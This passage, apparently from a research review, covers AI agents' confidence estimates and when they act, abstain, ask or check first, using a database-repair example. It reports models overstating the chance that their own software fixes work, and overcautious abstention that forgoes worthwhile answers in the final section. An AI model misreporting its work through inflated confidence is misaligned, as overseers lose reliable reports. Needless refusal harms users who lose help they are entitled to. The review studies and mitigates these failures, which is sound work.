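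The estimating agent could read files but not run or change anything. Before the attempt, it saw the task and the existing code. During the attempt, it saw the working agent's actions up to the 25%, 50% and 75% points of its steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the proposed fix. In another version of the review, it was asked to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The table gives the average estimate at each point, in per cent.

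| Model | True success rate | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After | After hunting for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 70 | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 | 47 |

Gemini 3 Pro's reviewers predicted that 77% of the fixes would work, and 22% did. Its estimates before the attempt were even less accurate. If the database agent trusted a 99% estimate for repairing in place (A), it would value the repair at 94 points, but if the true success rate were 22%, the repair would be worth −368 points.

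Reading the finished fix didn't help the estimating agents tell good fixes from bad ones. For all three models, AUROC was slightly lower after the attempt than before it: 0.58 against 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.51 against 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.55 against 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5. None of these differences is statistically significant by itself, and the figures are rough because there were only 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes. But none of the models showed the large improvement that seeing the fix should bring.

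Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible fix reassures the reviewer. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the estimated chance of success was 45% beforehand, because the working agent would have to know the exact name of a setting. After reading a tidy-looking fix, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the fix failed.

Estimates made partway through an attempt had a different fault, in that they fell about as much when the attempt succeeded as when it failed. Confidence fell as the work went on in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's attempts and 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell slightly more in successful attempts, and three-quarters of the way through, its average estimate was below its true success rate. A rule that stopped work whenever confidence dropped would have abandoned good repairs along with bad ones.

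The falling confidence that Kaddour and colleagues found seems to contradict Barkan and colleagues, whose Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked. Barkan and colleagues' agents judged their own work partway through, while Kaddour and colleagues had an outside agent read a partial record, with a prompt that asked about signs of confusion. The tasks and models also differed. Either the outside viewpoint or the prompt's mention of confusion could explain the falling confidence, but neither experiment separates the two.

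### Asking the reviewer to look for bugs

Telling reviewers to look for bugs lowered their estimates of a fix's chance of working by 12 to 15 percentage points. The share of failed fixes that a reviewer rated at 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. One failed fix was a one-line change that added a field to a library catalogue's search. An ordinary reviewer gave it 85%, but the reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that a later step would remove the field, and gave it 25%. Looking for bugs took nearly twice as many steps and cost 52 cents a review instead of 23.

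When most fixes fail, lower estimates will be closer to the truth, so the improvement in calibration doesn't prove that the reviewers learned anything. If they had, they should have lowered their estimates more for fixes that failed than for fixes that worked. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by nearly the same amount for both, 12 points for fixes that failed and 11 for fixes that worked. Gemini 3 Pro lowered its estimates by 18 and 5 points, and Claude Opus 4.5 by 16 and 8, which suggests that they found real faults, although both differences could be due to chance (*p* = 0.18 and 0.09).

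The prompt also made the models disagree more. Before the attempts, all three made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When they reviewed the attempts using the bug-hunting prompt, all three agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct. Agreement among these models was therefore poor evidence that a fix would work.

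Favouritism doesn't explain the overconfidence either. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own fixes an average 74% chance of success and Gemini 3 Pro's fixes 51%. But Gemini gave its own fixes a lower average, 72%, than GPT's, 91%. Both models were overconfident about both sets of fixes.

### Single questions and more recent models

Models do better when they rate an answer to a single question. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports an expected calibration error, the average gap between stated and actual success rates, of 0.07 for both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The one human tester scored 0.05. Among Claude Sonnet models, the error fell from 0.17 for Sonnet 4 to 0.11 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.10 for Sonnet 4.6, in line with the trend that Barkan and colleagues found in the Claude family. Among Opus models, it rose from 0.12 to 0.14 and then fell to 0.07.

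Claude Opus 4.5 had a calibration error of 0.14 on these questions, but 0.37 when it reviewed software fixes in Kaddour and colleagues' study. An agent that is well calibrated on a question-answering test may therefore still be unable to predict whether a long repair will work.

Among mid-2026 models, calibration varied by developer. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers at least 90% confidence. Those answers averaged about 98% confidence, but about 82% were correct. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated under ordinary conditions and mildly overconfident in the harder "buried" condition. A 16-point error matters for the database because an 82% success rate is just below the 83% needed to make repairing in place worth attempting.

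When a task has a deadline, judging feasibility includes predicting how long the work will take. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to predict their own running time. The agents in the main experiments, Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, mostly overestimated it, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their own work will take. So models are not overconfident about everything, but an agent with this bias could reject a safe method because it wrongly expected to run out of time.

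### Choosing which contracts to accept

Barkan and colleagues told each model that it was a software contractor and offered it nine contracts in a row, so that it could use its estimates to decide which to accept. For each contract, the model saw a BigCodeBench problem, stated its chance of success, and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it had to write the code, and it gained $1 if the code worked and lost $1 if not. It then learned the result and its total profit before the next offer. Hidden reasoning was again turned off.

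Barkan and colleagues picked the problems from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that none had. There are 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable problems in a row of nine, and they used each order once, with a slightly altered set for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. A model that accepted every contract would therefore succeed on exactly half of them and make an average profit of zero. A model that always predicted correctly which problems it would solve would make an average of 50 cents per offer.

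Since the gain and the loss are equal, the attempt threshold L/(G + L) is 50%. A model that maximizes expected profit should accept any contract it is more likely than not to complete.

By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the offers, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its choices, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract than on the first, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models kept predicting success more than half the time, although if they had accepted at random, about half of the contracts they attempted would have failed.

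The models that earned more did so because they declined more offers, and had become only slightly better at telling solvable problems from unsolvable ones. They mostly declined the offers they had rated lowest. Declining at random wouldn't have helped, since the average contract is worth nothing. For example, a model that accepts half the contracts and succeeds at 70% of those makes 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 20 cents per offer.

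### Were the choices rational?

To find out whether the models acted on their estimates, Barkan and colleagues grouped the decisions by how much money the model had at the time. In each group, they found the confidence level that best separated acceptances from refusals. These cut-offs correctly sorted nearly all of every model's decisions. Each model acted roughly as if it were maximizing expected utility given its own estimates, but those estimates were too high, so its choices were not the best ones.

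The cut-offs also give a measure of risk aversion. At the cut-off *p*, the model is indifferent between accepting and declining, so with *w* dollars in hand

*p* × u(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × u(*w* − 1) = u(*w*)

When *p* is 80%, the equation holds only if losing a dollar lowers utility four times as much as gaining one raises it. If the model's risk aversion is constant (the CARA curve), α is about 1.4 per dollar. By this measure, all the models were risk-averse at every level of wealth. Most were less risk-averse once they had lost more than $2, a little like people who gamble more when they are behind.

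A high cut-off could also mean that a model discounts its own estimates. Suppose only half of the contracts it rates at 80% succeed. If it had noticed this, it would refuse everything below 80% even if it cared only about average profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptances sharply while lowering its stated chances only a little. Barkan and colleagues take this as a sign of strong risk aversion, but the model could equally have learned to discount its own estimates. It was prompted to decline any contract it wasn't confident about and to treat past failures as evidence of overconfidence, which encouraged such discounting.

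The test of rationality is also fairly easy to pass. It accepts any consistent cut-off, so a model that took every contract would pass with a cut-off of zero. The model also had to state its percentage immediately before its decision, which would make a glaring mismatch between them unlikely. More importantly, the gain and the loss were always $1, so the experiment can't show whether a model would accept contracts only at better odds if failure cost more.

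### When the penalty changes

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, repeated the same questions with different penalties for a wrong answer, up to 100 points. In their test, RiskEval, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining scores zero. The attempt threshold, the chance of being correct above which answering scores better on average than abstaining, is therefore λ/(1 + λ). This is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

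They tested ten models from 2025, including small versions of GPT-5, two Gemini Flash models, Llama 4 Maverick, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without reasoning. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and the still harder Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

The models almost never abstained, even as higher penalties for wrong answers raised the confidence needed to justify answering from 50% to 99%. Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty, which is correct, since the penalty doesn't affect the chance of being right. On GPQA with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence only 0.5% of the time. Its average confidence was 68%, so it should have abstained on almost every question.

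Wang and colleagues then calculated the score each model would have had if it had answered only when its stated confidence was high enough to justify risking the penalty. The table covers penalties (λ) of 10 and above. They divided each score by 1 + λ to make scores comparable across penalties. On this scale, always abstaining scores zero and getting everything wrong scores close to −1.

| Model | HLE: own choices | HLE: using its confidence | GPQA: own choices | GPQA: using its confidence |
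|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.775 | −0.462 | −0.149 | −0.058 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.842 | −0.185 | −0.288 | −0.020 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | −0.610 | −0.033 | −0.107 | 0.002 |

GPT-5-nano would have avoided almost all of its loss on HLE if it had acted on its own confidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash would still have incurred about 60% of its loss, because it was often very confident and wrong. Models lose points both by estimating their chances badly and by failing to act on their estimates, in proportions that vary by model. Wang and colleagues emphasize the failure to act, writing that models often "know" how uncertain they are. That is a fair description of GPT-5-mini on GPQA, where its calibration error was about 0.09,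 but it is too generous for HLE, where the errors ranged from 0.47 to 0.85.

Following a model's stated confidence doesn't always improve its score. On the school mathematics problems, GPT-5-nano was underconfident, and the rule would have made it skip questions it could answer. Its average score across all penalties would have fallen from 0.434 to 0.425.

Telling the models in a second prompt to abstain if they weren't confident enough made almost no difference.

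### What stated confidence predicts

These comparisons assume that a model's stated confidence is its estimate of the chance that its answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tests that assumption. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, with no information about the choice it would face later. It then saw its answer again and had to choose between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know".

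A model's confidence predicted whether it would stand by its answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. If confidence is an estimate of correctness, it should predict both about equally well. AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the model's choice than for correctness, across eight models and four sets of questions, with different prompts and rating scales. The models ranged from GPT-4o (2024) to Gemma 4 (2026), and half used reasoning.

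Kumaran also examined the probability that a model gives to its answer as it writes it, which an experimenter can read from the model's output, and adjusted these probabilities for calibration. In the four models without reasoning, they separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did (AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, against 0.51 to 0.68). They predicted the model's choice about as well as they predicted correctness.

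This gap might be expected even if the ratings are honest estimates. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 70%, its ratings will predict its choices perfectly but correctness imperfectly. To address this, Kumaran removed from the stated confidence whatever it shares with the output probabilities. What was left still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64 for ratings in words, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). This is persuasive if the output probabilities contain nearly all the model's evidence about correctness. For reasoning models they probably don't, since stated confidence predicted correctness better than they did in four of the seven comparisons, so the argument is weaker for those models.

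Kumaran also examined the internal activity of Gemma 4 immediately after it answered, before it was told that it could withhold the answer. A simple classifier trained on this activity predicted whether the model would later withhold its answer with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Shifting the activity in a direction associated with stated confidence changed how often the model withheld its answer. He concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer, though it also carries some information about whether the answer is correct.

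If that is also true of agents, putting stated confidence into an expected value formula is partly circular. The database agent's "95%" for repairing in place would partly reflect an inclination to go ahead, and the formula would then count that inclination as a reason to do so. This is a guess about agents, because Kumaran's tests used questions and answers. The results are still a reason for caution about the near-perfect match between estimates and choices in the contract experiment, since a model whose percentage reflects what it is about to do will look rational whether or not it has weighed the options.

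### Why the two experiments on choices seem to disagree

Barkan and colleagues describe models whose choices fit their estimated chances of success, but the models that Wang and colleagues describe ignore such estimates. The two groups' experiments differed in almost every respect.

| | Barkan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a piece of Python code | Answer an exam question |
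| Payoffs | Gain 1 or lose 1 every time | Gain 1 or lose up to 100 |
| When the model decides | Before attempting the task | In the same reply as its answer |
| Form of the reply | A percentage, then yes or no | An answer and a confidence level, or "ABSTAIN" |
| Feedback | Result and total profit after each contract | None |
| Advice | Decline if not confident; learn from failures | In one version, abstain if not confident enough |
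| Models | Llama, GPT and Claude models from 2024 and 2025, hidden reasoning off | Ten models from 2025, many of them small versions, some with reasoning |
| Test of a good choice | Any consistent cut-off | The cut-off that the penalty requires |

The difference in the last row resolves part of the conflict. A model that acts whenever its confidence is above 80%, regardless of the stakes, would pass the first test and look mildly risk-averse. In RiskEval, its cut-off would be right when the penalty was 4, too high when it was 1 and far too low when it was 100. The contract experiment doesn't rule out a fixed cut-off of this kind.

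But a fixed cut-off of 80% can't explain what GPT-5-nano did. Its average confidence on HLE was about 51%, so with that cut-off it would have abstained often, but it hardly ever did. The form of the question probably matters. Barkan and colleagues asked for a yes or a no before the model had done any work. The RiskEval prompt allowed abstention but also included the sentence "Provide your best answer in your own words", which stayed in the version that instructed models to use their confidence. Once a model has worked out an answer, giving it may be the easiest way to finish the reply.

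*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) measured how much a prompt's wording can affect abstention in small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) from 2024 and 2025. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned none and abstaining earned *t* points, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above *t*. With *t* at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more, but the abstention rate fell by less than one percentage point.

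So that the models didn't have to estimate anything, Moon then showed each one its own earlier answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, repeated the scoring rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the models averaged 0.04. Better calibration wouldn't have helped, because the models didn't compare the probability with the threshold even when they had both.

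Larger models seem to respond to stakes at least a little, as they did in several experiments Moon summarizes. In one by Kalai and others, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold *t* rose, though at 0.75 and 0.9 they would have scored higher by abstaining every time. Wu and others found that frontier models declined more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, but fewer than they should have. The models chose better when the decision came as a separate question, or when they answered, estimated their confidence and worked out the expected value in separate steps. This supports the idea that the contract format, with its separate decision, helped the models Barkan and colleagues tested.

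A prompt can also lead models to abstain without mentioning a penalty for errors. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) told models that some multiple-choice questions might have no correct option, and to pick an extra option if none was clearly right. It then estimated the confidence at which a model was equally likely to answer or abstain. Like the contract experiment, this method can locate a model's cut-off, but it doesn't test whether the cut-off moves when the penalty for mistakes increases.

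None of these studies tested the same models on both kinds of task, so we can't say how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the format. The models in the contract tasks also received feedback, which could have taught some of them to be careful, although Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from it and GPT-4.1 did not. It is also unclear why directly telling the models in RiskEval to use their confidence had so little effect, when a single line about the form of the reply greatly changed how Moon's models behaved.

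An experimenter could use the database example as a test by offering an agent the two repairs, telling it both success rates, and changing only the loss if the records are destroyed. If that loss is 50 points instead of 500, repairing in place is worth 85 points and becomes the better choice. An agent that chose the same repair at both losses would be ignoring the stakes, even if it gave sensible percentages for each repair. The experimenter could then withhold the success rates and ask for the agent's own estimates in a separate conversation, to see whether any worse choices came from wrong estimates or from not using them.

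## What can an AI system do when its estimates are unreliable?

If the database agent estimates that repairing in place (A) has a 95% chance of working, its owner can check how often earlier repairs worked when the agent gave that figure, or make the agent ask before it overwrites anything. It may also be possible to change the repair so that the accuracy of the estimate matters less.

### Correcting estimates with past results

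Recalibration replaces a stated probability with the success rate of past tasks that got a similar figure. Suppose the owner has kept this record:

| Method | Stated chance | Past attempts | Successes | Recalibrated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In place | 95% | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| In place | 85% | 100 | 76 | 76% |
| On a copy | 55% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| On a copy | 35% | 50 | 14 | 28% |

As in the earlier example, the agent would pick A if it used its own estimates of 95% for A and 55% for repairing a copy (B). The recalibrated chances match the true ones, so it picks B. An in-place repair looks worth 10 points at the agent's estimate of 85%, but −44 points when its chance of success is based on the record.

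This works even if the agent's estimates are inaccurate, as long as a given estimate keeps corresponding to the same actual success rate. The record also has to be fairly long. With 180 successes in 200 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from 85% to 93%, which puts A's value between about 10 and 60 points.

Moon measured how much data is needed to recalibrate a model's ratings of its own answers to factual questions. A separate rule released an answer only if its recalibrated chance of being right was above 75%. Without recalibration, the rule did far worse than never answering. It was still slightly worse after recalibration on 100 graded questions, but 200 were enough to make it better than never answering, and using 2,540 added little more.

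If developers can read the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, they can recalibrate those instead of its stated confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.03 to 0.11 for recalibrated probabilities and 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence. The comparison somewhat favors the probabilities, because stated confidence was not recalibrated.

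A correction learned on one kind of task can fail on another. Moon fitted a correction on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. At a threshold of 75%, the rule answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if it had answered none. A correction fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA was too cautious but did no harm. The owner of the database agent has the same problem if the agent's record comes from small databases and the next database is huge.

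The reliability of an agent's confidence can also depend on the stage of the task. Lin and colleagues followed agents through runs of up to 50 steps and found overconfidence that appeared only late in a run and had been hidden by averaging over all stages. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict better than a baseline that used only the step number.

Choosing the action with the highest score can also make recalibrated estimates inaccurate. If all the estimates are equally reliable, recalibration corrects for the optimizer's curse because it lowers the high scores before the agent chooses. But suppose that when the agent estimates a 95% chance of success, familiar repair scripts work 95% of the time and unfamiliar ones 75%. If the agent's record contains equal numbers of each, recalibration lowers the estimate to 85%, and an in-place repair looks worth 10 points. Now suppose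 the agent starts writing dozens of new scripts and running the one with the highest score, so that nine out of ten of the scripts it runs are unfamiliar. Only 77% of its repairs will work, and the average repair will be worth −38 points.

The record also leaves out the actions the agent declined to take. If the agent never attempts in-place repairs that it rates below 83%, it will never find out that some of those ratings were too low.

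Recalibration of this kind doesn't help the agent tell good repairs from bad ones that have the same score, so the agent needs a better score. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate checker on 8,000 question-and-answer pairs and compared it with the original model's recalibrated judgement of the same answers. With the checker, the share of TriviaQA questions answered rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, and the error rate among those answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the checker also beat the recalibrated judgement but scored worse than abstaining every time.

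### Training with scoring rules and penalties

The usual reward for training a reasoning model is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) explains. Under this reward, it makes no difference whether the model says it is 50% or 99% sure. A proper scoring rule gives the best average score to a model that states the true probability. One example is the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between the stated probability *q* and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). If the true probability is *p*, the average penalty is

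*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The model can change only the first term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. A model trained on this penalty alone could avoid it completely by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in them. A separate reward for correct answers removes that incentive.

Another approach is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling models to answer only if they are more than *t* confident, and that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*). This is RiskEval's scoring rule with the penalty calculated from the threshold, so a threshold of 75% means a penalty of 3.

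*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that scoring models on accuracy rewards unwarranted guessing. The original version of the paper examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI's summary of that version, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two models. On a set of factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on the rest. Accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, but if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, it scores −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

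The 2025 paper concedes that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of a mistake, but this is impractical for a general benchmark. Setting such a penalty is more practical for a database owner, who may have a fair idea of what the records are worth.

The two approaches are closely related. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong one loses *t*, and the model answers whenever its stated probability *q* is above *t*. If we average the score over every threshold from 0 to 1, a correct answer earns *q* − *q*²/2 and a wrong one loses *q*²/2. With *y* as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, both cases fit

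½ × [*y* − (*q* − *y*)²]

This equals half the difference between a reward for being correct and the Brier penalty. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a reward of this form. The model learns to state one probability, and a separate rule then withholds any answer whose probability is below the user's threshold.

### Does training change decisions?

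Training can change how often a model abstains without teaching it to apply the threshold. Moon trained a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, to answer or abstain at stated confidence thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 50%, it answered 31% of the test questions. At 30%, a threshold not used in training, it should have answered more but answered only 17%. At 75%, it answered 1% of the questions, but more than 93% when also asked to keep its reply to a few words.

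A version that Moon trained on four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose: 64% at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. It also did better than always abstaining at two thresholds it had not been trained on, 40% and 60%, but not at 75%. The request for a short reply still eliminated its caution.

Moon also tried to train OLMo 3 to give better probabilities. In two of three runs, the model learned to output 29% for almost every answer. This reduced its average overconfidence, but near-identical probabilities don't show which answers are worth giving. Both kinds of training worked better on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, although Moon ran each only once on that model.

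Terven and colleagues trained a larger open model, Qwen3-14B, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. They tried four versions with three runs each, and their changes to the training produced no consistent gains.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trains one version of a model for each penalty. According to Moon's summary, these versions beat a separate threshold rule when penalties were high, while a single model given the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it. A specialized version is useful if the stakes stay the same, but an agent trained for a loss of 500 points would still avoid repairing in place even after a backup had cut the loss to 50.

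These experiments used fairly small models and short factual questions, so training may work better elsewhere. For now, it seems safer to have the model supply the probability and let ordinary code compare it with the threshold, because Moon's models responded badly to a threshold even when they were told the probability.

### Asking for help, with a guarantee

Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should ask which bowl the person means. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of answers large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate.

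The language model lists four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. KnowNo keeps every option whose probability reaches a cut-off. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

The cut-off comes from past scenarios in which people have marked the right option. Suppose there are 19 of these and we want the right option to be in the set 90% of the time. The cut-off is then the second-lowest of the probabilities that the model gave to the right options. If a new scenario comes from the same source, the probability the model gives to its right option is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has at most a 2 in 20 chance of falling below the cut-off. With a cut-off of 20%, a robot that gave the plastic bowl 70% and the metal bowl 25% would ask, because both are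 above the cut-off.

Ren and colleagues used 400 past scenarios and a slightly stricter cut-off. For tasks with several steps, they took the lowest probability the model assigned to a correct option at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards some answer letters, the system still met its target of 85% correct plans by asking for help more often, 86% of the time compared with 67% for the original model.

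But the guarantee holds only if new scenarios resemble the old ones, the person answers correctly, and the robot can do what it has chosen. In tests in an office kitchen, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. Similarly, the owner can tell the database agent which repair to use, but may not know whether it will work.

The guarantee also treats all mistakes alike. If the right option is missing 15% of the time, those cases could all be harmless or all be disasters. The method doesn't take the size of the loss into account, so an owner who stands to lose 5,000 points instead of 500 would have to choose a stricter target.

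### When is asking worth the cost?

Suppose a person can tell for certain whether a repair would work, and asking costs *k* points of their time. The agent makes the repair if the answer is yes and otherwise does nothing. With a chance of success *p*, a gain G and a loss L, the three choices are worth

- Ask: *p*G − *k*
- Act: *p*G − (1 − *p*)L
- Abstain: 0

Asking is better than acting when (1 − *p*)L is more than *k*, and better than abstaining when *p*G is more than *k*. The agent should therefore ask when

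*k*/G < *p* < 1 − *k*/L

If asking about A subtracts 10 points, the agent should ask whenever A's chance of success is between 10% and 98%. At 90%, asking has an expected value of 80 points, and acting without asking has an expected value of 40. For a repair that could gain 100 points or lose 20, the agent should ask only if the chance of success is between 10% and 50%.

But the agent has to use its own estimate to decide whether to ask. If it thinks A is 99% likely to work when the true probability is 90%, it expects a question to save only 5 points and doesn't ask, even though the question would save 50. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before software tasks averaged 99%, so an agent with similar estimates would hardly ever ask. The owner would do better to require approval for every in-place repair until a record shows that the agent's estimates are good enough.

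### Agents that ask for clarification

Models seldom point out unprompted that a request is incomplete. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models answered 471 questions that lacked necessary context. They mentioned the gap, or the assumption they were making, in only 27 answers, and 52% of the 471 answers were wrong.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tried to make agents ask the user for clarification more often by separating doubt caused by a hard task from doubt caused by an incomplete request. At each step, the agent rated how confident it was in its action and how incomplete the request was. If the second rating reached 0.5, it had to ask. Matsnev tested this with five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, after removing details such as a product's colour from half of the requests.

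The results varied widely between models. On the shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 asked questions about 83% of the incomplete requests, compared with 30% when it gave a single confidence figure. GPT-5.1 asked questions about only 11% of them, and about three-quarters of its questions concerned complete requests. On the household tasks, 94% of GPT-5.1's questions were justified, but it missed about half of the incomplete requests.

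Asking the models to assess themselves may also have distracted them. Matsnev thinks the agents spent their reasoning on whether the request was complete and neglected the task. Average success across all the tasks fell from 28.6% when the models gave a single confidence figure to 27.0% when they gave the two figures. A difference that small could be due to chance, but GPT-5.1's success on a set of website tasks fell much further, from 32% to 19%.

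Matsnev concludes that the agents' confidence in their actions was useful for ranking cases but needed recalibration before it could be read as a probability. GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate on every set of tasks, with a calibration error between 0.24 and 0.66. When it reported a single confidence figure, its final rating still separated successes from failures well on the ordinary shopping and household tasks (AUROC about 0.85), but on the website tasks the AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing.

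Some of the apparent skill at ranking may come from run length. One of Matsnev's measures multiplied together an agent's confidence at each step. On the household tasks, ranking shorter runs above longer ones worked at least as well, because failed runs tended to be longer.

### Changing the action

An agent can also test a repair before relying on it. Suppose the agent can only apply A or do nothing, and a perfect check would show whether A will work. The agent would repair the 90% of databases where A works and leave the others alone, gaining 0.9 × 100 = 90 points on average. Without the check, A gains 40 points on average. The check is therefore worth at most 50 points, the expected loss it prevents.

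The check is worth less if the agent has other options. If the agent can choose between A and B but has only one attempt, the check lets it use B whenever A would fail. That plan is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95 points, compared with 50 for B alone, so the check is worth 45. If there is time for both repairs, the agent should try B, the free one, first and check A only if B fails. The check then raises the plan's value from 70 to 95, a gain of 25 points on average.

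Real checks are sometimes wrong. Suppose the agent tests its in-place repair script on a copy, and the test passes 95% of the scripts that would work and 20% of those that would fail. If the agent runs only the scripts that pass, A is worth 0.9 × 0.95 × 100 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 500 = 75.5 points, and the test is worth 35.5 points. A check that gives only a partial answer can also help, as distinguishing light damage from heavy damage did in the earlier example.

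A check is useful only if its result could change what the agent does. For example, if the agent would lose nothing by trying B and failing, it has no reason to predict whether B will work before trying it.

The agent can also make the dangerous action reversible. Suppose the storage system can take a snapshot of the disk, which deducts 5 points, and restoring from it works 99% of the time. A is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 0.01 × 500 − 5 = 84.5 points. Overestimating A's chance of success by one percentage point now raises its apparent value by about one point instead of six. The repair would be worth attempting even if it worked only 10% of the time, so the agent hardly needs an accurate estimate.

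However, if the agent trusts a snapshot that doesn't work, it may attempt repairs it would otherwise refuse. A repair with a 50% chance of success is worth 42.5 points with a working snapshot but −205 without one, so it makes sense to test the restore before starting the repair. Restoring the disk also won't undo effects elsewhere, such as orders that another program has already sent using the wrong data.

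### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Results of similar past tasks | The next task is of a new kind, or the agent picks actions in a new way |
| Training | Many tasks with known results, and access to the model | Decisions don't follow the stated threshold |
| Conformal prediction | Past cases with the right option marked, and a person to ask | The right option doesn't work when carried out |
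| Asking for clarification | A person who knows what they want | The agent misses the gap or asks needlessly |
| Checking first | A test that can change the choice | The test misses a fault |
| Reversible action | A working copy or snapshot | Some effects can't be undone |

An owner with a new agent has no past results, so they can't recalibrate its estimates yet. Working on copies is a sensible start because it protects the originals and starts a record. That record will be most useful for later repairs on copies and less useful for repairs in place, since a copy lacks some of what the live system has.

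If the disk is failing and nobody is awake to answer, asking won't help either. The agent can still take a snapshot if there is somewhere safe to store it.

### The cost of too much caution

An agent that refuses every risky repair gives up A's 40 points whenever it has no copy to work on. Moon's results show a similar loss. At a threshold of 50%, models told to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" answered 7% of questions. A rule using recalibrated probabilities answered 46% of the same questions and got 71% of those right. Compared with always abstaining, the rule gained nearly four times as many points as the models did, although the recalibration used questions from the same test.

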